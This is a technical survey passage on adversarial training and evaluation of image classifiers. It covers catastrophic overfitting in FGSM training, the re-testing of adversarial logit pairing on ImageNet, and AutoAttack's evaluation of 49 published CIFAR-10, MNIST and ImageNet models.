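This doesn't happen at every budget. Mądry and colleagues noted that for smaller $\epsilon$ the loss is often close to linear over the allowed range, and FGSM then finds nearly the same images as PGD.

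### Sudden collapse during training

A network trained with FGSM often becomes robust at first. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that it can then lose all of this robustness within a couple of epochs, or passes through the training images. They called this catastrophic overfitting. The name is a little misleading, because ordinary overfitting leaves performance on the training images high, whereas here accuracy under PGD drops to 0% on those images too.

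Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the collapse around epoch 23 of 30 when they trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$.

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

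Their usual PGD test used 50 steps and ten restarts. Until the collapse, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, which produced an average loss at most 1.05 times as high. Gradient alignment measures how closely the gradient at an image matches the gradients at nearby points.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed a similar run more closely by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Despite the drop under PGD-10, accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. A multi-step attack with too few steps can therefore miss the collapse completely.

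### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues avoided the collapse at $\epsilon = 8/255$ with little extra compute by starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. They tested each network using PGD with 50 steps of size 2/255 and ten restarts, and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Training attack (sizes out of 255) | Unaltered images | PGD-50, 10 restarts |
|---|---|---|
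| FGSM from the original image, step 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation, step 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255 and fell to zero above 11/255. The best one-step recipe took 12 minutes on a single graphics card, compared with 69 minutes for PGD-7 under the same fast training schedule. Wong and colleagues concluded that the one-step recipe was as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy reported by Mądry and colleagues, but the PGD-7 network that Wong and colleagues trained themselves was 4.6 points better than their one-step network.

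They attribute the benefit of a random start to variety. FGSM from the original image changes each pixel value by the full budget or not at all, so the network never trains on changes in between. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the changes it found did tend to lie between zero and the full budget, whereas on a network that had not collapsed they were mostly near the full budget.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found a similar pattern by varying the size of the FGSM step on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. A step of 6/255 did little damage, but a step of 2/255 lowered accuracy sharply. They call this epsilon overfitting. The network has learned to classify correctly at the distance used in training, but it makes errors in a band closer to the original image. A single step of 8/255 goes past this band, while PGD's smaller steps land in it.

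Andriushchenko and Flammarion disagreed that variety was the key factor. They first changed PGD-10 training so that every perturbation ended at a corner of the allowed set, with each pixel value moved by the full budget. The resulting network had 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD-10 training, so a network can become robust without training on smaller changes to pixel values. This result applies only to multi-step training, and one-step training might still need the variety.

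Their second argument deals with one-step training directly. A random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, because some pixel values start on the far side and don't reach the edge. For step size $\alpha$, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

With $\epsilon = 8$, this gives 6.5 for a step of 8, 7.1 for a step of 10, and exactly 8 for a step of 16. At a step of 16, the perturbation is as long as in plain FGSM, and Wong and colleagues saw training collapse again.

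Training using FGSM with a fixed step of 7 and no randomness worked about as well as using a random start with a step of 10, as expected if perturbation length is what matters. When training was stopped before any collapse, accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts was 45.35% for the fixed step of 7 and 45.60% for the random start. Plain FGSM with a step of 8 reached 36.35%.

A random start also only postpones the problem to larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255 and the random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, networks trained with a random start already had 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255. The one ImageNet result at 6/255 is harder to explain, because robust accuracy fell to 0.1% with a random start but stayed at 20.6% with plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and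 Flammarion didn't have the resources to repeat that experiment with other random seeds.

### Loss of local linearity

Shorter perturbations help, on this account, because FGSM is only reliable where the loss is close to linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close it is by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random nearby point $x+\eta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\right)\right]$$

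This gradient alignment is 1 when the loss is linear within the budget and about 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. Its fall from 0.95 to 0.05 means that, after the collapse, the gradient at the image was nearly unrelated to the gradient a few units away. FGSM then produces nearly harmless images, and the network keeps training on them.

They traced the change to one filter in a network with a single layer of four filters, trained at 10/255. The filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Small random changes to the image switched many of the filter's outputs from zero to positive, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about where it had been before the collapse. They found no single filter responsible for the change in deep networks.

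The best evidence that low alignment causes the collapse, and isn't just a symptom of it, comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who added a penalty on misaligned gradients, called GradAlign, to FGSM training. With the penalty, the collapse didn't occur even at 32/255. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) supports the same explanation. It reports that adding noise to the training images also prevents the collapse, and attributes this to better local linearity.

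Training with GradAlign took about three times as long as training with FGSM. The robust accuracy of GradAlign networks also depended more on the test attack at larger perturbation budgets. At 8/255, it was 47.58% under PGD-50 with ten restarts and 44.54% under AutoAttack. At 16/255, it was 28.88% and 20.56%, respectively. Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat both drops as the usual difference between the attacks, but the drop at 16/255 is more than a quarter of the PGD-50 accuracy.

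### Training with two steps

Training with two large attack steps can be almost as good as training with seven small ones. Wang and Zhang trained one CIFAR-10 network with 7 steps of size 2 and another with 2 steps of size 8. Both attacks used random starts and a perturbation budget of 8.

| Test attack | Trained with 7 steps of 2 | Trained with 2 steps of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 88.2% |
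| FGSM | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| PGD-7 | 51.2% | 50.5% |
| PGD-20 | 47.6% | 46.7% |
| PGD-100 | 47.2% | 46.2% |

The difference grew from 0.1 points under FGSM to 1.0 under PGD-100, so the two-step network was slightly weaker than it appeared under shorter attacks. But going from 20 PGD steps to 100 lowered both networks' accuracy by half a point or less. Wang and Zhang took this as a sign that stronger training attacks don't necessarily produce more robust networks, and then developed a one-step method that also perturbs the labels.

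The two-step attack is stronger in one respect, because two steps of 8 can move any pixel value from one edge of its allowed range to the other, which seven steps of 2 can't quite do. The second step also uses a new gradient, so correctly classifying the endpoint of one predictable step isn't enough to resist the attack.

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, two-step training nearly matched ten-step training at 8/255, with 48.43% robust accuracy against 50.04%. At 16/255, ten-step training gave 33.24%, but two-step training averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14.00 over five runs, so some of those runs must have collapsed.

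### The fast and "free" networks under AutoAttack

"Free" adversarial training, which Ali Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, saves computation by getting the gradients for the pixels and the weights from the same backward pass. It uses them to update the perturbation and the weights at the same time. The method trains on each batch several times in a row, typically eight on CIFAR-10, and carries the perturbation over from one pass to the next. The perturbation therefore builds up over several steps while the weights are also changing.

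Croce and Hein later attacked a network of this kind and one trained with the random-start recipe of Wong and colleagues:

| Attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | FGSM with random start | "Free" training |
|---|---|---|
| Originally reported | 46.06% | 46.19% |
| PGD variant on cross-entropy, 100 steps | 45.90% | 43.66% |
| PGD variant aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 43.22% | 41.64% |
| AutoAttack | 43.21% | 41.47% |

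Both networks kept about nine tenths of their reported robustness, whereas robustness fell to zero under plain FGSM training. For the random-start network, almost all of the drop came from targeting each wrong class separately. An untargeted attack on the same type of loss, run five times, left accuracy at 46.64%. More PGD steps on cross-entropy would therefore probably have changed little.

One-step training doesn't seem to cause these drops. A PGD-trained network from Leslie Rice and colleagues lost 3.58 points between the cross-entropy attack and AutoAttack, more than either network in the table.

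The MNIST result held up less well. Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had a reported accuracy of 88.77% at a perturbation budget of 0.3, but AutoAttack reduced it to 82.93%. The gradient-free Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 83.07%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 86.34%, so some gradient masking is likely. The PGD-trained MNIST challenge network lost only 1.12 percentage points in the same evaluation.

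"Free" training has a limit too. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 0.00% for it under PGD-50 with ten restarts.

### Causes and remedies proposed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what starts the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to features that several classes share, which almost disappear from the network when it loses robustness. This is a correlation, and the loss of these features could as easily be a result of the collapse as its cause.

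Pan looked for the cause of the collapse in the weights. Training programs often keep a running average of the weights, and in Pan's FGSM run this average stayed robust while the robustness of the current weights collapsed. Pan then moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along this line, but after the collapse, robustness under PGD-10 fell by 69–77%. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust region. This better explains why the collapse persists than why it starts.

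Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. In one case, raising the threshold to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch and reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.61% to 7.94%.

The reset doesn't fix plain FGSM training, whose average eventually drifts too. Pan also combined the reset with a one-step method that keeps the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none collapsed with them, but Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The PGD-10 check can also miss a collapse. One collapsed run kept a high score on the held-out images while losing its robustness on the test set.

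Teymourian and colleagues instead adjust the step size during training. Their method compares the gradients before and after the attack step, which training already computes, and shortens the step when they are dissimilar. In one FGSM run, the similarity began to fall about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. They also draw a random step size for each pixel value, but this seems to matter less. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, accuracy under PGD-10 was 45.56% with the full method, 45.35% without the random draw and 17.23% without the adaptive step size.

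They also tested with AutoAttack, which lowered their method's accuracy on PathMNIST to 35.54%, about ten points below its PGD-10 result. N-FGSM and AAER, two earlier remedies that had worked on CIFAR-10, fell to 1.90% and 1.89%. Avoiding the collapse on one dataset is thus weak evidence that a method will avoid it on another.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes an FGSM variant that adapts the norm it uses and needs no random noise. In the main tests, which use PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, the variant does not collapse at 8/255. The paper also reports an AutoAttack result of 49.62% on CIFAR-10, but for a version with a noisy start and an extra training term.

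The broadest comparison uses the protocol of *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which Pan wrote with Xin Yao. It trains more than twenty fast methods on the same architecture and schedule, without extra data. Pan lists their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training method | AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% |
| "Free" training | 44.34% |
| PGD | 44.33% |
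| LIET, a 2025 one-step method | 49.99% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the protocol keeps the weights from the epoch with the best PGD-10 result on held-out images. Random-start FGSM remains unreliable even with this selection, since its score has a standard deviation of 5.33 points. The best one-step methods now match PGD training with weight averaging on CIFAR-10, and Pan's method takes about half as long as ordinary PGD training.

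LIET leads Pan's method by 55.97% to 54.63% under PGD-50 but trails it by about half a point under AutoAttack. PGD-50 was enough to show that neither network had collapsed, but compared with AutoAttack it overstated LIET's robustness by six points and Pan's by four.

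## Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

In early 2018 it was still unclear whether adversarial training could work on ImageNet. PGD training had succeeded on the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but according to Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, every defence tried on ImageNet had an accuracy of 1% under strong multi-step attacks. They reported 27.9% with their new method. Four months later, researchers at MIT ran a longer attack on a network released with the method's code, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

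### The penalty and the claim

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) extends adversarial training by also teaching the network to give a perturbed image the same logits as the original. For a batch of $m$ images $x^{(i)}$ with perturbed versions $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$, the loss is

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\left(f(x^{(i)}),\, f(\tilde{x}^{(i)})\right)$$

where $J$ is the adversarial-training loss, $f$ gives the logits and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The function $L$ grows with the squared differences between the two sets of logits. Suppose a perturbation moves the logits for "cat", "dog" and "truck" from 9, 7 and 1 to 8, 7.5 and 1. The label is still "cat", but the penalty is positive, so training pulls the two sets back together.

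Kannan and colleagues computed $J$ on a mixture of unaltered and perturbed images, which worked better for them than using perturbed images alone. They gave the attacker full access to the network and a budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. All their ImageNet attacks, in both training and testing, targeted either a random class or the least likely one. They didn't use untargeted attacks because ImageNet has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog, and they didn't consider it meaningful to turn one breed into another. They counted an image as correct if the network still gave the right label, whether or not the attack had reached its target.

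An Inception-v3 network scored 0.7% after ordinary training, 3.9% after PGD training on the mixture and 27.9% with logit pairing. A 101-layer residual network with pairing reached 30.2%. The paper's abstract compares 27.9% with 1.5%, the result for an older form of adversarial training. Logit pairing had added only 3.2 points on MNIST and 2.5 on SVHN, so the 24-point gain on ImageNet was surprising.

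The longest attack behind these figures took 10 steps of at most 2/255 each. Like PGD-7 on CIFAR-10, this attack couldn't reach the whole allowed set. From a random start, three in eight pixel values began too far from a given edge of their allowed range to reach it.

### The re-test with up to 1,000 steps

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) started from the released evaluation code, which ran 20 PGD steps by default. Raising this to 100 steps lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

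With random target classes and a budget of 16/255, this attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of the images. An untargeted version reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the results for budgets from 0 to 16/255, next to those of an ordinarily trained network. At 16/255, both networks had roughly 0% accuracy.

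They plotted how the loss changed during an attack on a single image. The attack succeeded on both networks but needed more steps on the one with logit pairing, and they found that this was generally true of other images. They didn't publish accuracy as a function of the number of steps.

To see why, they changed an image in two directions at once, the sign of the gradient and a random direction, and plotted the loss over the resulting plane. For some images, the loss surface of the network with logit pairing was bumpier than that of the ordinary network, and lower close to the image.

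### Steps, step size and restarts on smaller datasets

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested a wider range of networks, including some trained with two other methods from the original paper that take less compute because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two random unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The tests used 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

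These are their Tiny ImageNet results for targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255 (step sizes are out of 255):

| Training | Unaltered images | 10 steps of 2 | 400 steps of 4 | 400 steps of 4, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 48.5% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 49.4% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| ALP, network released by Kannan and colleagues | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
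| Half perturbed images | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half perturbed images, with ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Only perturbed images | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Only perturbed images, with ALP | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released ALP network looks like the most robust of the eight under the 10-step attack, but it comes fifth under the strongest attack, behind every network whose main loss included perturbed images. Adding ALP to training in which half the images were perturbed raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 4.1 points. When all the training images were perturbed, adding ALP raised that accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.2 points. Some robustness therefore survived the strongest attack, but most of it came from adversarial training.

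Restarts mattered most on MNIST. With a budget of 76.5/255, logit squeezing had an accuracy of 70.6% under the usual attack of 40 steps of size 2.55. An attack with 200 steps of size 50 reduced this to 39.0%, and restarting that attack 10,000 times reduced it to 5.0%. ALP, even without perturbed images in the main loss, kept 88.9% accuracy under the same 10,000 restarts, compared with 88.0% for a PGD-trained network.

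On CIFAR-10, at 16/255, the same kind of ALP network kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, and a PGD-trained network kept 6.7%. The first figure is barely above, and the second is below, the 10% that a network would score by giving every image the same label, since the ten classes are equally common. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether ALP's remaining advantage over adversarial training was real robustness or a further effect of the distorted loss surface.

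### Why a short attack can stall

Neither re-test examined how training produces such surfaces, but the form of the penalty suggests an explanation. During training, a short attack moves an image $x$ to a point $\tilde{x}$, and the penalty compares the logits at only those two points. The network can make the penalty small by becoming stable across the whole budget, or by changing the surface near $x$ so that the short attack ends somewhere harmless while adversarial examples remain elsewhere within the budget. The training loss doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, and the second is probably easier to learn. FGSM training fails in a similar way, with one step instead of several.

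PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a nearly flat loss surface alone would not stop it. Bumps in the surface can stop it by reversing that sign from one step to the next, so that the steps partly cancel out.

Suppose that a pixel value has to rise by 16 to cause an error, and that each step moves it by 2. Because of the bumps, six of every ten steps raise the value and four lower it. After 10 steps it has risen by only 4, and the attack appears to have failed. After 40 steps it has risen by 16, enough to cause the error. The overall slope led towards the error throughout, so the attack only needed more steps. This fits what Engstrom and colleagues observed: attacks on the ALP network took longer but still succeeded.

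A wide enough bump can trap the search at a local peak, but a larger step or a restart may get past it. The MNIST results for logit squeezing seem to fit this explanation, since steps as large as two thirds of the budget and thousands of restarts both helped. Mosbach and colleagues also ran PGD 10,000 times on individual MNIST images against a network with clean logit pairing. For some images, the attack succeeded only from a good starting point.

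However, a bumpy loss surface doesn't prove that a network isn't robust. The MNIST network that kept 88.9% accuracy had a local peak in the loss at the unaltered image, which is a poor place to start an attack, yet 10,000 restarts produced few further errors.

### How far the training explains the gap

The threat model explains little of the difference between 27.9% and 0.6%, because both tests used targeted attacks with full access to the model and limited changes to 16/255 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Only the 0.1% result, which comes from untargeted attacks, falls outside the threat model for which Kannan and colleagues had claimed robustness.

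However, the re-test attacked a residual network, whereas the 27.9% was for an Inception-v3 network. Kannan and colleagues accepted the re-test's result but told the MIT researchers that the paper's figures came from other models, which they hadn't released. According to Mosbach and colleagues, the residual network was also trained with adversarial images only in the pairing term, while the original paper mainly recommended training on a mixture of unaltered and adversarial images. The re-test therefore shows that the released network wasn't robust, but it didn't test the network behind the 27.9%.

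The Tiny ImageNet results suggest how much training affects robustness. The network trained on the recommended mixture with ALP scored 13.5% under the strongest attack, about ten points more than the released network. Its score still fell by almost half, from 26.3% under 10 steps. The released network scored 31.8% under 10 steps despite having almost no robustness, so a score near 30% under that attack is weak evidence that any ALP network is robust. The unreleased ImageNet models were probably more robust than the re-test suggests, but their accuracy under a strong attack was probably well below 27.9%.

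Engstrom and colleagues also criticised the use of targeted attacks in training, because the min-max objective requires maximising the loss for the correct label, which targeted attacks don't do. The evidence from Tiny ImageNet is mixed. When half the training images were perturbed and ALP wasn't used, switching to untargeted attacks raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 17.9%. When all the training images were perturbed, the same switch lowered it from 16.3% to 12.5%.

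### Adversarial training under 2,000 steps

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (December 2018), Xie, Wu and colleagues showed that PGD training could work on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, even with targeted attacks. They trained only on perturbed images, each made with 30 PGD steps. Training a 152-layer residual network took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

They also added denoising blocks to the network. Perturbations that are hardly visible in an image can cause strong, noisy responses in the network's inner layers. The best version of the block replaces each of these responses with a weighted average of responses from across the whole image, then adds the result to the original signal.

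In their main test, Xie and colleagues attacked ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 10 to 2,000 steps of PGD, aiming for a random wrong class. The denoising network classified 65.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 55.7% after 10 attack steps, 45.5% after 100 and 42.6% after 2,000. Without denoising, accuracy fell from 52.5% after 10 steps to 39.2% after 2,000. Increasing the steps from 1,000 to 2,000 reduced accuracy only slightly.

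About three quarters of the denoising network's drop between 10 and 2,000 steps had therefore happened by step 100. The 10-step attack used steps of 1.6, so it could move a pixel value by at most 16, half the allowed range. The longer attacks used steps of 1 and could cross the whole range by step 32. This extra reach probably caused part of the early drop, but the last 2.9 points came between steps 100 and 2,000.

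A 10-step attack could also rank networks in the wrong order. A related network that won a 2018 competition for defences scored 56.0% after 10 steps, slightly better than the denoising network above. After 100 steps it scored 40.4%, about five points below the denoising network.

Most of the robustness came from adversarial training, since denoising added only 3.2 points at 10 steps and 3.4 at 2,000. Without denoising, the network reached 52.5% at 10 steps, far above the 3.9% that Kannan and colleagues had reported for PGD training without logit pairing. The two networks had different architectures and training recipes, but the result shows that the earlier baseline understated what PGD training could do on ImageNet.

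The curve comes from a single kind of attack, which is easier to resist because its target is random. Getting a classifier to label a terrier as a container ship is normally harder than getting it to label the terrier as another breed. The 42.6% would probably be lower against an attacker who accepted any wrong label.

### ImageNet robust accuracy in 2026

The most common ImageNet test is now an untargeted attack with a budget of 4/255. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes it as harder to defend against than a targeted test from 2019, so current results aren't directly comparable with the 2,000-step curve.

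The ImageNet table on RobustBench's PyPI page has entries up to 2024. The top network, MIMIR Swin-L, is a large vision transformer with 59.68% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 78.62% accuracy on unaltered images. A ResNet-50 trained with the fast one-step method of Wong and colleagues has 26.24% robust accuracy.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 46.69% for 30 ImageNet entries on RobustBench. This average seems to include an ordinarily trained network with 0% robust accuracy. Without that network, the entries in the PyPI table average 48.1%.

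In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a higher score for a much larger network that isn't in the table. They trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on a dataset of more than a billion web images, and it reached 71.0% under AutoAttack and 83.9% on unaltered images. To reduce the computation, they used small images and weak attacks for most of the training, then finished with a short phase of full-size images and three-step PGD.

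Some claimed improvements have not held up. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added an operation to trained networks that suppresses small variations in their inner responses. They reported that this raised the best AutoAttack result on ImageNet from 59.56% to 62.12%, but the PyPI table lists their modified Swin-L network at 58.92%, slightly below the original. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench reports that an attack adapted to the new operation lowered the modified network's accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%. An adapted attack may also explain the lower ImageNet figure.

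For adversarially trained networks at this smaller budget, extra PGD steps make little difference. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), going from 20 steps to 100 lowered the accuracy of four ImageNet networks by half a point or less, while AutoAttack lowered it by a further 2.3 to 4.1 points.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison, testing 21 robust networks on the same 1,000 images. Every network was less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, by 1.1 to 6.0 points and 2.9 on average. For the 17 networks whose rankings they compared, the two attacks gave almost the same order (rank correlation 0.994). PGD-100 thus overstated these networks' robustness but ranked them well, whereas the 10-step attack on Tiny ImageNet had ranked a network with almost no robustness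 first.

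## A test of 49 published models with a stronger set of attacks

The researchers who re-tested adversarial logit pairing wrote attacks by hand for that one defence. This is slow, and a weak defence can still be considered robust if nobody attacks it. In 2020, Croce and Hein instead ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, with the same settings on 49 networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the published one.

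### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of Auto-PGD, which differs from ordinary PGD mainly in its step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other, and shortens them when progress stalls. It also uses momentum, combining three quarters of the usual PGD step with a quarter of the previous move.

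Auto-PGD decides whether to halve the step size at fixed checkpoints. Each checkpoint comes after a fraction $p_j$ of the total number of steps, where

$$p_0 = 0,\quad p_1 = 0.22,\quad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06)$$

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

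- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

For example, if fewer than 15 of the 19 steps between steps 22 and 41 raise the loss, the search halves the step size. The second condition detects cycling, where one large drop in the loss cancels many small gains. After each halving, the search returns to the best point it has found. If the step size halves at every check, the final step has size $\epsilon/128$.

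The user chooses only the number of steps, which also determines how long the attack explores with its largest step size. A 1,000-step run does so for its first 220 steps, so its first 100 steps can differ from those of a 100-step run.

### What 1,000 steps of a fixed size achieve

Croce and Hein compared this rule with ordinary PGD by attacking MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, some from Mądry and colleagues and others trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues. They used 1,000 test images and ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, from $2\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon/100$.

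The loss levelled off after a few steps at all but the smallest step sizes, and the level it reached depended on the step size. With the smallest step sizes, the loss kept rising for longer, but the results were no better. Croce and Hein concluded that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

A fixed step size can limit how high an attack pushes the loss. If the loss is highest when a pixel value is 3 above the original, and each step moves it by 2, the search goes from 2 to 4, where the gradient reverses, and then back to 2. It never reaches 3, however many steps it takes. A step of $\epsilon/100$ could get much closer, but it needs 200 steps to cross the allowed range and is more likely to settle on the nearest peak.

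Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum at every budget from 25 to 1,000 steps, and it almost always lowered robust accuracy further. With more steps allowed, its loss rose more slowly at first but finished higher. On most adversarially trained networks, though, the limit that a fixed step size puts on the loss has little effect on measured robust accuracy. The difference is about a quarter of a percentage point on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

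### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

A higher cross-entropy loss doesn't always bring an attack closer to causing an error. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image. In the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 30% and the runner-up 20%, so it still classifies the image correctly, with a cross-entropy of 1.196. In the second, it gives the correct class 35% and another class 57%, so it is wrong, although the cross-entropy is only 1.057. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first image.

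The CW loss avoids this problem because it compares the correct class directly with its strongest rival. However, its size depends on the scale of the logits, which a network can change without changing any label. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by another difference between logits to get the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{CW}(x,y)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

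Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If a picture of a cat gets logits of 9 for "cat", 7 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", the CW loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/8, or −0.25. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes the CW loss to −200 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.25. The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 as long as the predicted label is right and becomes positive once it is wrong.

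AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at one wrong class $t$:

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The denominator has to change because the old one would keep the loss at −1 whenever the target was in third place. Auto-PGD runs on this loss once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 999.

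Croce and Hein compared the nine targeted runs with five untargeted runs on the DLR loss. The targeted runs gave lower accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. On MNIST, the untargeted runs gave lower accuracy on six of nine networks. Croce and Hein kept the targeted version because another part of AutoAttack was stronger than both on MNIST.

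### FAB and Square Attack

The other two attacks search differently. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that causes an error, as the original Carlini-Wagner attack does. It repeatedly finds a nearby point on the boundary between the correct class and a target class by treating that boundary as flat. If the smallest change it finds fits within the budget, the image counts as broken.

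Square Attack, the only attack in the set that doesn't use gradients, randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps a change if it brings the image closer to being misclassified.

| Part of AutoAttack | Work per image | Uses gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | Yes |
| Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss | 9 runs of 100 steps | Yes |
| FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100 steps | Yes |
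| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | No |

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) reports that running the full set of attacks on an image takes 9,727 forward or backward passes through the network. Square Attack accounts for about half of them. Only images that survive every attack need all 9,727 passes.

### Results for the 49 networks

The networks came from papers at leading conferences and a few other sources. Of the 49, 43 were trained for robustness in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and six in the $\ell_2$ norm. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell more than 10 percentage points below the published figure for 13 networks, and more than 30 points below it for eight of those. The median drop over all 49 was 3.9 points.

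The one exception was a network by Chongli Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack gave 52.84% and the original paper reported 52.81%. That paper had used a PGD variant with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or 36,000 gradient computations per image. A very thorough PGD search can therefore match AutoAttack, but it takes much more computation.

Used alone, the four attacks were far less reliable than the set:

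| Attack alone | Networks where it beat the published figure | Largest gap to the best of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss | 45 of 49 | Under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

Square Attack's 17 successes included all nine MNIST networks. Every attack failed badly on at least one network where another worked, which is the main reason to combine different kinds of search.

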